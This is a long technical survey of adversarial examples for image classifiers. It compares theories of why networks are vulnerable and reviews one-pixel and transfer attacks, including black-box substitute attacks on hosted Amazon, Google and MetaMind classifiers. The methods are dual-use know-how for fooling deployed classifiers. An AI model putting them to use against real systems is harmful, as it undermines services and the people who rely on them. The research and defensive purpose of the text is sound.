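Researchers agree that FGSM fools a linear classifier because hundreds or thousands of small changes to the input add up to a large change in the score. They disagree about whether the same effect explains the errors of deep networks, and about why training produces classifiers that are vulnerable to it. This effect can't explain the one-pixel attack, which changes too few values for small effects to accumulate.

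### The linear explanation as a causal claim

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that near-linear behaviour in a space with many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples, and is their main cause in deep networks. Designers favour units that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. One example is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

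The most direct evidence for linearity in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" comes from one picture of a 4. The paper moves the picture forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction and records a maxout network's ten class scores. The scores followed nearly straight segments as ε grew, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε. The network's design does not guarantee that wrong answers will persist like this, and their persistence counts against the older idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. The straight segments are weaker evidence for linearity, because the design of a maxout network forces its scores to follow them.

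A linear score also keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, so a near-linear network should give confident answers to meaningless inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, a softmax classifier without hidden layers on 59.8%, and an RBF network on none. The noise was not limited to valid pixel values, so these images were very far from any digit.

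The RBF network comes closest to a controlled test of the linear explanation, because its units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern. When FGSM fooled it, its confidence averaged only 1.2%, which fits that explanation. However, it differs from a maxout network in more than its linearity.

Two other results weaken rival explanations. The MP-DBM, which was trained generatively, still had an error rate of 97.5%, and averaging twelve maxout networks hardly helped (91.1%). Images made against just one of the twelve fooled the whole group 87.9% of the time, so the cause cannot be a quirk of each network. Both results fit any explanation in which networks share a weakness, so they don't favour linearity in particular.

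A recent experiment looks like a modern version of the RBF test. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of a ResNet-34 network for CIFAR-10. The new layer picks the class whose stored centre is closest to the image's features in straight-line distance, instead of computing a weighted sum for each class. Both versions had ordinary training. Under APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, the standard network's accuracy collapsed at a very small ε, while the distance-based network's accuracy stayed high.

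This does not show that linear decisions are the cause, because picking the nearest centre is itself a linear decision. If z is the list of features and m is a class's centre, then

−‖z − m‖² = 2m·z − ‖m‖² − ‖z‖²

The ‖z‖² term in the squared distance is the same for every class, so the class with the nearest centre m also has the highest value of 2m·z − ‖m‖², a weighted sum plus a constant. The difference between the two networks must therefore come from the features they learned or from how well the attack found adversarial examples. A network that resists attack without any robust training may have masked gradients. Wang discusses this risk for a more complex defence built on the same idea.

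### A theorem for random networks

The claim that near-linearity is enough now has a mathematical proof for one kind of network. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with d inputs, k hidden units and one output:

f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)]

Here ψ is a fixed nonlinear function. Each weight in w₁ to wₖ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each a is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has length √d, so a typical input value has size 1. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class.

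They proved that, with high probability, one step along the gradient changes the sign of f(x). The length of this step does not grow with d, the number of values in the input, so the perturbation shrinks relative to the input in proportion to 1/√d. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√d is 1.8%, though constants in the theorem could make the actual figure several times larger.

The proof rests on three facts about these networks:

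- The output has a size of about 1, because the k terms have random signs and mostly cancel.
- The gradient also has a length of about 1, so if the slope stayed the same, a step of length 1 would change the output by about 1.
- The slope does stay nearly the same. It changes noticeably only over distances comparable to √d, the length of the input itself.

The network can be very nonlinear over long distances and still be almost linear over the short distance to the nearest adversarial example.

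The theorem has one version for smooth functions ψ and another for ReLUs. The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so the proof for that version bounds how many units a small step can switch on or off. The ReLU version needs somewhat more hidden units than inputs, and both versions exclude networks whose width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In experiments, a gradient step changed the sign for all 10,000 samples once d and k both exceeded 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but the deeper ones had to be larger to reach 100%.

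Later papers extended the theory. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers networks with several layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for two-layer networks with a broader range of activation functions ψ.

The theorem uses a gradient step with an ℓ2 limit rather than FGSM's sign step. More importantly, it applies to untrained networks with random weights. Such a network's answer is neither right nor wrong, so the theorem shows only that its output is unstable. Training makes the weights depend on the data, whereas the proof assumes the two are independent. Training can also make the output much larger or smaller relative to the gradient. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge that some trained networks resist a single gradient step and that theory does not yet explain why some of these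 still fail against several steps. Their result does show that this instability can occur without overfitting, a shortage of data or misleading patterns in the pictures.

### The one-pixel objection

The same theory gives no reason to expect one-pixel attacks to work. In these random networks, the gradient with respect to each input has a similar size, so changing the output by 1 through a single input would require changing that input by about √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 55 times the input's typical size, which is more than the valid pixel range allows.

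Su and colleagues objected to the 2014 explanation that classifiers are so sensitive because many small changes add up. Changing one pixel was enough to fool a classifier on many images, so they wrote that this accumulation "might not be necessary" to explain the sensitivity.

In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 784 weights of size 0.05, FGSM with ε = 0.25 shifts the score by 9.8. Changing one grey pixel from 0 to 1 shifts it by only 0.05, or 1/196 as much. In a two-class model, that would change the label only if the correct class had a probability below 51.2%. A colour pixel has three values, so changing it can shift the score by up to 0.15, which could change the label if that probability were below 53.7%.

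A one-pixel attack can therefore succeed only if the margin is very small, if the classifier gives that pixel an unusually large weight, or if the classifier responds nonlinearly to such a large change. Small margins seem to help, since the attack succeeded more often on the altered Kaggle images, where the networks were less confident. But they cannot be the whole explanation. *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) reports that changing one pixel in a picture of a horse lowered a ResNet's confidence from 99% to 52%. The natural logarithm of the odds fell from about 4.6 to 0.1, which is 30 times the shift of 0.15 in the linear example. The attack still counted as a failure, because "horse" remained the most probable label.

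A linear classifier can give a few pixels unusually large weights. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained one to tell 3s from 7s after rescaling each MNIST pixel separately. Pixels near the edge of the frame rarely vary, so rescaling magnified the variations that did occur, and a few of these pixels came to dominate the weights. An attacker could then change the label by altering pixels that were not part of the digit. The logistic regression model that Galloway and colleagues trained on FGSM images also relied on a few pixels, which gave it a similar weakness.

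The 2026 tests of sparse attacks on robust CIFAR-10 networks also provide evidence of nonlinear responses. The gradient poorly predicted the effect of changing a pixel, but it would have predicted the effect exactly if the networks were linear.

Many small changes are enough to fool a classifier, but the objection shows that they aren't necessary. A weaker version of the linear explanation still holds, because a linear classifier with a few very large weights would also be vulnerable to a change to a single pixel.

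### How the effect of one pixel spreads

In a convolutional network, a single pixel affects many outputs. The first layer of the all-convolutional network that Su and colleagues attacked applies 96 filters to every 3×3 window of the image. A pixel away from the edge lies in nine windows, so it affects 864 outputs. In the second layer, which has the same design, it can affect 2,400.

Vargas and Su followed this spread through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the original and altered pictures through the network and compared each layer's outputs. At each position, they recorded either the largest or the average difference across all the layer's filters. They call the results propagation maps.

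In a successful attack, the difference between the network's outputs for the original and altered pictures began as a small spot and grew. In the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the positions, and some differences were nearly as large as the largest output for the original picture.

The difference often spread through the network in failed attacks too. In one failed attack, it faded until it was barely visible in the last layer, but in another, on the horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack. A changed pixel in a picture of an airplane also had a strong effect on the last layer, yet the network's confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. Averages over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were similar, except that the successful ones tended to change pixels nearer the centre of the image.

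Differences that spread widely are therefore not enough to change the label. The last layer turns its inputs into class scores, and large differences in those inputs can cancel out or raise the score of the correct class. The maps show the size of the differences but not which class they favour, so they cannot explain why one attack succeeds and another fails.

Vargas and Su also tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each successful attack, they applied the same colour change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels and, separately, to a random pixel. The table gives success rates as percentages. The last two rows cover only images where the original attack worked.

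| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original one-pixel attack | 59 | 33 |
| Same change, neighbouring pixel | 33.1 | 31.3 |
| Same change, random pixel | 4.9 | 3.1 |

Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the patches of the image that individual units respond to, and not in single pixels. Neighbouring pixels share most of these patches. In a layer with 3×3 windows, for example, two adjacent pixels share six of their nine windows. But moving the change by one pixel still made the attack fail about two thirds of the time, so the exact position matters too. They also suggest that an adversarial pixel works by drawing the network's attention away from the object, but they did not test this.

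### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin also challenged the linear explanation, arguing that linear behaviour is not enough to produce adversarial examples. They constructed two classes of 100×100 images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and gave equal weight to every pixel on the right. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half past mid-grey, which people would also see as moving the image towards the other class. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

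FGSM changes the answer of a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, only if ε is greater than the size of the score divided by ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, if a classifier has 5,000 weights of size 1 and gives a black image a score of size 2,500, ε has to exceed 0.5. Linearity makes the small changes add up, but it doesn't guarantee that the score is small compared with ‖w‖₁. An explanation of adversarial examples also has to cover why training leaves that ratio so low.

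They also dispute that having more inputs makes a classifier easier to fool. After enlarging MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, they found that fooling the classifier on 99% of digits still took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel. The number of inputs had grown 51-fold, but so had the classifier's score. The test is not conclusive, because enlarging a picture adds pixels without adding detail.

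One explanation is that the boundary between two classes can be tilted so that it passes close to the images. Suppose the average images of the two classes lie at −1 and 1 along one direction, and images hardly vary in a second direction. A boundary that crosses the line between the averages at a right angle is 1 away from each. If the boundary tilts by 81° towards that line, it still separates the two classes, but the distance falls to cos 81°, or 0.16. An attacker can then cross it with a small step in the second direction, to a point where real images are almost never found.

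Such a tilt barely reduces accuracy, so testing on ordinary images would not reveal the problem. If the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of pictures.

Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilting to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with noise, so that no general rule could classify them all. A classifier with a suitable penalty on its weights tilted by 3°. Without the penalty, it fitted every training image, including the noise, and tilted by 87°. Its adversarial examples then had faint, noise-like perturbations similar to those for deep networks. On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty increased the tilt from 4° to 83°, and the test error was lowest at an intermediate tilt.

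Another of Tanay and Griffin's results fits the overfitting theory poorly. The classifier they trained on rescaled pixels was tilted by about 86°, yet it misclassified only 1.2% of test digits, compared with 2.7% for the classifier in their enlargement test. So strong tilting can occur alongside better accuracy on new digits. They only hypothesized that their theory extends to deep networks.

A classifier's decision boundary may be tilted along directions in which the data vary little, even if overfitting does not cause the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing this tilt.

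### Too little data

A classifier can also have badly chosen weights because it has seen too few examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies a simple model with two classes, in which each class's points are normally distributed around its average and the two averages are exact opposites. In the setting it analyses, a classifier can learn to classify new points accurately from a single example, but it needs many more to resist ℓ∞ perturbations.

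For example, suppose that images have 10,000 values, each averaging 1 or −1 depending on the class, with noise of standard deviation 5. The simplest classifier uses one training image as its list of weights. A new image of the same class then gets a score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so the classifier is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can therefore lower the score by 0.5 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 20,000, which is nearly always enough to change the predicted class.

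Averaging 25 training images divides the noise in the weights by five. The typical score is still 10,000, but the average size of the weights falls to about 1.2, and the same attack lowers the score by only 5,800. The extra images hardly affect accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was already near 100%, but they make the classifier robust to this attack.

*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, states that robustness in this model requires at least on the order of √d examples, where d is the number of values in an image. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as the standard deviation of the noise grows no faster than the fourth root of d. When the noise grows at that rate, reducing it to the size of the signal takes a number of examples proportional to √d, because averaging n examples divides the noise by √n.

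The proof applies to this model, whose independent noise does not describe real pictures. MNIST also has about 6,000 training examples of each digit, compared with √784, which is 28. The comparison is rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but it makes a shortage of data an unlikely cause of logistic regression's 99% error rate on 3s and 7s. The result may matter more for deep networks and photographs, where classes differ in far more complicated ways.

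### Patterns that predict the label but do not survive an attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explain the badly chosen weights differently. They argue that the weights are useful because ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the label. Training rewards accuracy, so a network uses these patterns along with visible ones such as ears and wings. They call the faint patterns non-robust features because a small perturbation can erase them or replace them with ones typical of another class.

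Their main test was to train a network on pictures whose labels all look wrong. On CIFAR-10, it works like this:

1. Train an ordinary network on the usual training images.
2. Choose a new label for each training image and use an attack to perturb the image slightly until the network gives it that label.
3. Store the perturbed image with the new label. A picture that still looks like a cat might now have the label "ship".
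4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
5. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

The new network learned to classify ordinary test images, even though it had trained only on images that people would consider mislabelled. Meaningless perturbations would have given it nothing useful to learn, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also appear in real pictures of the new class.

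*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the experiment. In one, the new labels are random, so the visible subject of a picture gives no information about its label. A network that relied on visible subjects would get about 10% of the test images right, the same as guessing. In the other, the new label depends on the original class, so every cat might be labelled a deer, for example. The visible subject then predicts the training labels perfectly but always gives the wrong answer on the test, so a network that relied on it would score 0%. The new networks generalised to ordinary images in both versions. In the second, they must have learned from the faint patterns even though the visible subject was a much more obvious and equally reliable clue.

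The relabelling experiment is strong evidence against the view that adversarial perturbations merely exploit overfitting or random errors in the weights, but it does not show that all of them use predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples are "bugs", which cross a badly placed boundary without adding or removing any pattern that predicts a class. The experiment cannot rule these out, because the new network could learn from a useful signal in only some of the images.

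One-pixel examples are good candidates for bugs. A single bright dot at a particular position is probably rare in photographs of dogs, so it is hard to see how it could help predict the label "dog". Repeating the relabelling experiment with one-pixel perturbations would test this. If the dots are bugs, a network trained on the randomly relabelled images should do no better than guessing.

### Features that share directions

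The newest explanation is that these errors come from how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with 20 units has only 20 independent directions, but the network may need to represent 100 features to classify well. If each feature is absent from most pictures, the layer can give every feature its own direction and let the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

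An attacker can exploit the overlaps between features. If a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each and the attacker may change every feature by 0.1, changing the feature itself contributes 0.1, and changing the others contributes another 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, five times as much. In ordinary pictures, the overlap does little harm because few of the 50 are active at once and their effects partly cancel.

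*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested the idea on very small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. The networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment on 30 networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, controlling the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was present. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dropped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The arrangement of the overlaps therefore matters as well as their number.

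Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training made the small networks store fewer features per unit. The average overlap in a robust network was half that in an ordinary one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also uses artificial models and public datasets to study the link.

The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training. For each, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's outputs from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the robust networks' outputs more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But a network's outputs could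 also be easier to rebuild because it stored fewer features, whether or not those features overlapped.

They then counted the active features in attacked images. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for PGD images, as the theory predicts. For FGSM images it was only 128. FGSM also fools ordinary ImageNet networks on most photographs, so a large increase in active features in the last layers does not seem necessary for a wrong answer.

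*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this explanation with the one by Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, to represent robust features, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2, to represent non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, even at two levels where the ordinary network kept all 100. It needed less superposition because it had fewer features to store.

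The set-up made this outcome likely. The attack could change the input by 10% of its average length, or roughly 1 with these settings, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. No network could have recovered a weak feature after an attack that large, so storing one was of little use. Elimadi acknowledges that the results come only from toy models and that researchers still need to test the explanation on real networks.

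### Which explanations are compatible?

The linear explanation is compatible with the other four because it describes how a perturbation acts on a classifier, while they describe how the classifier came to have weights that make this possible. Even in superposition, the overlaps add up linearly from many small effects. The pockets proposed in 2013 fit much less well, because moving a digit along a straight line produces long, unbroken stretches of wrong answers.

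Boundary tilting and non-robust features can describe the same thing. A faint pattern that helps separate two classes is a direction in which pictures vary little, and a network that uses the pattern tilts its boundary towards that direction. Tanay and Griffin accepted that tilting can improve accuracy, but guessed that the adversarial examples of deep networks came from harmful tilting caused by overfitting. The relabelling experiment suggests that much of the tilting in CIFAR-10 networks improves accuracy.

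The explanations still in dispute lead to different predictions. If the main problem is noisy weights, ordinary training on far more pictures should make a classifier robust, but if the problem is useful but faint patterns, more pictures would only teach the network to use them better. A network large enough to give every feature its own direction should be robust if superposition is the main cause. It would still be vulnerable if it relied on faint patterns, because an attacker could change those directly.

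The experiments behind the four rival explanations all used perturbations that can spread over many values, so they provide little evidence about one-pixel attacks. The best available explanation for those attacks is that some images have small margins and some networks respond very strongly to a large change in one small patch.

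## Do images that fool one network fool others?

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model it was not made for. Transfer matters because an attacker who cannot see the weights of the model under attack (the target) can run FGSM on a different network (the source) and send the altered images to the target. FGSM images often transfer, but the rates vary widely with ε, the two networks and how researchers count successful transfers. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether one-pixel images transfer.

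### Two ways to count

In their ImageNet study, Kurakin and colleagues took the images that the source classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The transfer rate is the share of these images that the target also misclassified. It measures how often an attacker would fool the target after testing every image on the source and discarding the failures. A simpler measure is the target's error rate on all the altered images, which also counts images that the target would have misclassified without any attack.

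The table gives both measures, in percent, for images made on one Inception v3 network with ε = 16/255. One target is a second Inception v3 trained from a different random start, and the other is the newer Inception v4. The attack in the last row takes many small steps towards the class to which the source network assigns the lowest probability.

| Attack | Error on the source | Transfer rate, v3 | Error, v3 | Transfer rate, v4 | Error, v4 |
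|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65 | 56 | 52 | 47 | 45 |
| Basic iterative method | 78 | 46 | 51 | 33 | 42 |
| Iterative least-likely class | 100 | 13 | 32 | 9 | 27 |

FGSM's transfer rate is 10 to 14 points higher than the basic iterative method's, but the error rate it causes is only 1 to 3 points higher, because the iterative method fools the source network on more images. The least-likely-class attack fooled the source almost every time, but it raised the second v3 network's error only about 10 points above the roughly 22% that such networks get wrong without an attack.

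Increasing ε improves transfer much more than it improves the original attack. Doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the number of images that fooled the source network by less than 1%, but raised the number that also fooled the target network by more than 20%.

On CIFAR-10, *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes an experiment with 101 VGG-19 networks and 10,000 adversarial examples, 100 for each of 100 test images. Targeted examples, which succeed only if the network gives one particular wrong label, transferred less often than untargeted ones. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred less often between two PGD-trained networks than between two ordinary ones, and less often between large PGD-trained networks than between small ones.

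### The 2014 evidence on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues tested an ordinary maxout network and one trained on FGSM images, each on FGSM images made to fool the other. The table shows each network's error rate in percent.

| Network tested | Images made on the ordinary network | Images made on the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 40.9 |
| Adversarially trained | 19.6 | 17.9 |

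Images altered to fool the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary network more than twice as often as they fooled the adversarially trained one. Almost none of these errors are ordinary mistakes, since such networks misclassify only about 1% of unaltered digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They took FGSM images that had fooled a maxout network and ran them through a softmax classifier without hidden layers and an RBF network. The softmax classifier gave the same wrong label as the maxout network for 54.6% of the images, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. On the images that each model also got wrong, its agreement with the maxout network was 84.6% for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network.

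Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Such networks would have similar weights, and therefore similar weaknesses, even when trained on different subsets of the data. They thought this explained a significant proportion of the shared mistakes, but not all of them.

An attack could transfer between classifiers whose weights are only partly similar. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 784 weights of size 0.05, FGSM with ε = 0.25 moves the score by 9.8. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size, but 40% of them have the opposite sign. The same perturbation still moves its score by 1.96 in the harmful direction, because 60% of the pixel changes move the score that way and 40% move it back. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only 0.35.

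The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, the gap between 54.6% and 16.0% largely reflects the classifiers' different error rates. Dividing each figure by that classifier's rate of agreement on shared mistakes gives the share of these images it misclassified, which is about 65% for the softmax classifier and only about 29% for the RBF network.

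The 84.6% agreement is far above the 11% expected if each model chose evenly and independently among the nine wrong digits. But some wrong labels are much more common than others. In a later MNIST experiment, described below, a classifier labelled 89% of altered 3s as 8s. If two models had the same most common wrong label for each digit and gave it 92% of the time, they would agree on about 85% of their shared mistakes, even if their labels for individual images were otherwise unrelated. Similar linear weights could produce this pattern, but so could the resemblance between digits such as 3 and 8.

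### Attacking through a substitute

An attacker normally needs a large set of labelled images to train a source network. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to get the labels from the target itself. Their attack uses only the class the target predicts, not its probabilities.

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
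2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on those labels.
4. For each image, compute how the substitute's output for the recorded label changes with each pixel. Make a new image by moving every pixel by 0.1 according to the sign of its slope.
5. Add the new images to the set, which doubles its size, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for several rounds.
6. Run FGSM on the finished substitute and send the results to the target.

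Six doublings turn 100 images into 6,400. The fourth step moves images in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's answers there give more information about its decision boundaries. Papernot and colleagues also tried using random noise to choose new images, but the substitutes did not learn from them.

The researchers' main target was a classifier trained by MetaMind, a company that built models from customers' data and returned only labels. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and the resulting classifier had 94.97% accuracy. They could not see its design or weights, so they trained substitutes to copy it. One substitute started from 150 MNIST test digits and reached 81.20% accuracy. Another started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad and reached 67.00%. With ε = 0.3, FGSM images made using these substitutes caused error rates of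 84.24% and 78.72%, respectively, on MetaMind's classifier, so even the less accurate substitute produced images that the target mostly misclassified.

Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on MNIST classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression as the substitute. After 800 queries, the error rate was 96.19% for Amazon's classifier and 88.94% for Google's, compared with about 8% on unaltered digits. According to Amazon's documentation, its classifier was also a form of logistic regression, which probably made it easier to fool. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples largely transfer between models trained with different techniques, including techniques other than neural networks.

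These rates depend on a large ε. Against a target that the researchers trained themselves, the error rate was 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5, which is large enough to turn ink and background the same grey. The substitute's design also matters more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited. At ε = 0.4, the error rates for nine designs ranged from 43% to 76%. A copy of the target's own design gave the highest rate, and removing all the convolutional layers lowered it most.

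Substitutes can also expose masked gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained a target on FGSM images with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM images made directly on the target fooled it 10.12% of the time, but images made on a substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. When they trained the target with ε = 0.3, neither attack fooled it more than 1.5% of the time at the same ε, though this result covers only single-step images, not PGD. Defensive distillation failed in the same way as training with ε = 0.15.

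### Why more steps can transfer less

A multi-step attack follows the source network's loss closely, including bends that other networks do not share. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that this makes the perturbation overfit the source. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, add that a single-step attack underfits the source. It follows only the broad slope at the original image, which other networks are more likely to share, but it often fails to fool even the source.

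Their remedy keeps the small steps but bases each one on a running total of the gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total starts at zero, α is the step size, and μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm stops a single steep gradient from dominating the total. Suppose μ = 1 and a pixel's slopes after this division are 0.004, −0.001 and 0.002 in three successive steps. The basic iterative method would brighten the pixel, darken it and brighten it again. The running totals are 0.004, 0.003 and 0.005, so the momentum method brightens it every time.

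Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, varied the image instead. Before computing each gradient, their attack, with probability 0.5, resizes the image at random and surrounds it with a random border of zeros. This keeps the steps from adding much to a perturbation that fools the source network only at exact pixel positions.

The table gives their success rates, in percent, for images made on Inception v3 with ε = 15/255. The experiment used only photographs that all the networks had classified correctly, so the attack caused every error. The last column is for an Inception v3 network with ensemble adversarial training.

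| Attack | Source | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Defended Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 8.0 |
| Basic iterative method | 99.9 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| With resizing | 99.9 | 35.5 | 21.4 | 5.5 |
| With momentum | 99.9 | 36.6 | 27.5 | 8.9 |
| With both | 99.9 | 63.9 | 47.9 | 14.3 |

Momentum and resizing together made the iterative attack more than four times as successful on Inception v4, without reducing its success on the source network. However, FGSM does not always transfer better than the plain iterative method. When Dong and colleagues made images using Inception v4, those from the iterative method fooled Inception v3 35.8% of the time, and those from FGSM did so 32.7% of the time.

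Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) describe a later variant of the same idea in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. Before each step, they compute the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would take the image. They also optimise the perturbation over several scaled copies of the image.

An attacker can also average the class scores of several source networks and attack the average. A perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. In a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, a network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained with their ensemble method won the first round for defences, and Dong and colleagues' momentum attack won both attack competitions. Xie and colleagues later tested their combined attack against the contest's top defences and official baselines. It succeeded 73.0% of the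 time on average, 6.6 percentage points more than the winning attack.

### Robust networks as sources

Most later transfer attacks include random resizing by default. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) found that resizing can weaken the attack when the source network was adversarially trained. Jiang and Chen ran the momentum attack for ten steps, with and without resizing at every step, and measured the average error rate of ordinary networks. The ImageNet targets included two transformers, ViT and Swin.

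| Source | ε | Error without resizing (%) | Error with resizing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 16/255 | 44.0 | 58.6 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 16/255 | 76.0 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8/255 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (Engstrom) | 8/255 | 29.1 | 20.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained (Rice) | 8/255 | 24.9 | 17.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary source gained 3.9 points when the attack resized the image in only 40% of steps. As a possible explanation, Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing shifts every network's gradient away from the best direction but also averages out noise in it. Adversarially trained networks have little such noise, so resizing would mostly weaken attacks that use them as the source. An evaluator who uses a robust source and leaves resizing on may overestimate how well the target resists attack.

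Attacks made on the adversarially trained source network transferred much better than those made on the ordinary one on ImageNet, but much worse on CIFAR-10. The degree of robustness may explain this. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that slightly robust source networks improve transfer on both datasets, and Jiang and Chen also found that transfer peaks at a low level of robustness. The two CIFAR-10 networks may be well above that level.

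### Do one-pixel images transfer?

Morshed and colleagues list transfer between models as an open question in their 2026 review of one-pixel attacks. They also found almost no standardised tests on the image encoders of vision-language models, which process pictures together with text. Without a measured transfer rate for one-pixel attacks, the best evidence comes from attacks that change more pixels.

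Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested images from their local search, which typically changes a few dozen pixels, on modified versions of the network they had attacked. Between 25% and 43% of the images fooled the modified versions too. Papernot and colleagues used their saliency-map attack on substitute models to make MNIST images, then tested the images on the target network. Changing 224 of the 784 pixels fooled the target 55.53% of the time on average, and changing 56 pixels fooled it 14.70% of the time. Changing one pixel would presumably work much less often, since on MNIST it seldom fools even a network attacked directly.

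The one-pixel attack is likely to transfer poorly for two reasons. It changes only one pixel, so it has nothing to fall back on if two networks respond differently to that pixel. An FGSM perturbation can survive many such differences because hundreds of its other changes still push the second network towards an error. The one-pixel search also tries thousands of positions and colours and keeps one to which the source network responds unusually strongly, which makes the result more likely to depend on a quirk of that network.

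Vargas and Su found that a successful one-pixel change usually fails at a neighbouring position, even on the same network. Two networks with the same layout of receptive fields might still share some weak spots. A simple test would be to show one network's successful one-pixel images to several others and compare their error rate with the rate for the same colour changes at random positions.

### Printed and photographed images

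An altered image may also have to fool a network after being printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary and adversarial ImageNet images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, without carefully controlling the light, angle or distance. Software then used codes in the corners of each page to straighten and crop the pictures, and an Inception v3 network classified them.

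The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the network classified correctly again after they were printed and photographed. The table gives results for ε = 16/255. Each row comes from a different random sample of about 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Attack | Accuracy, unaltered photos (%) | Accuracy, adversarial files (%) | Accuracy, adversarial photos (%) | Destruction rate (%) |
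|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
| Basic iterative method | 72.9 | 28.4 | 49.0 | 40.4 |
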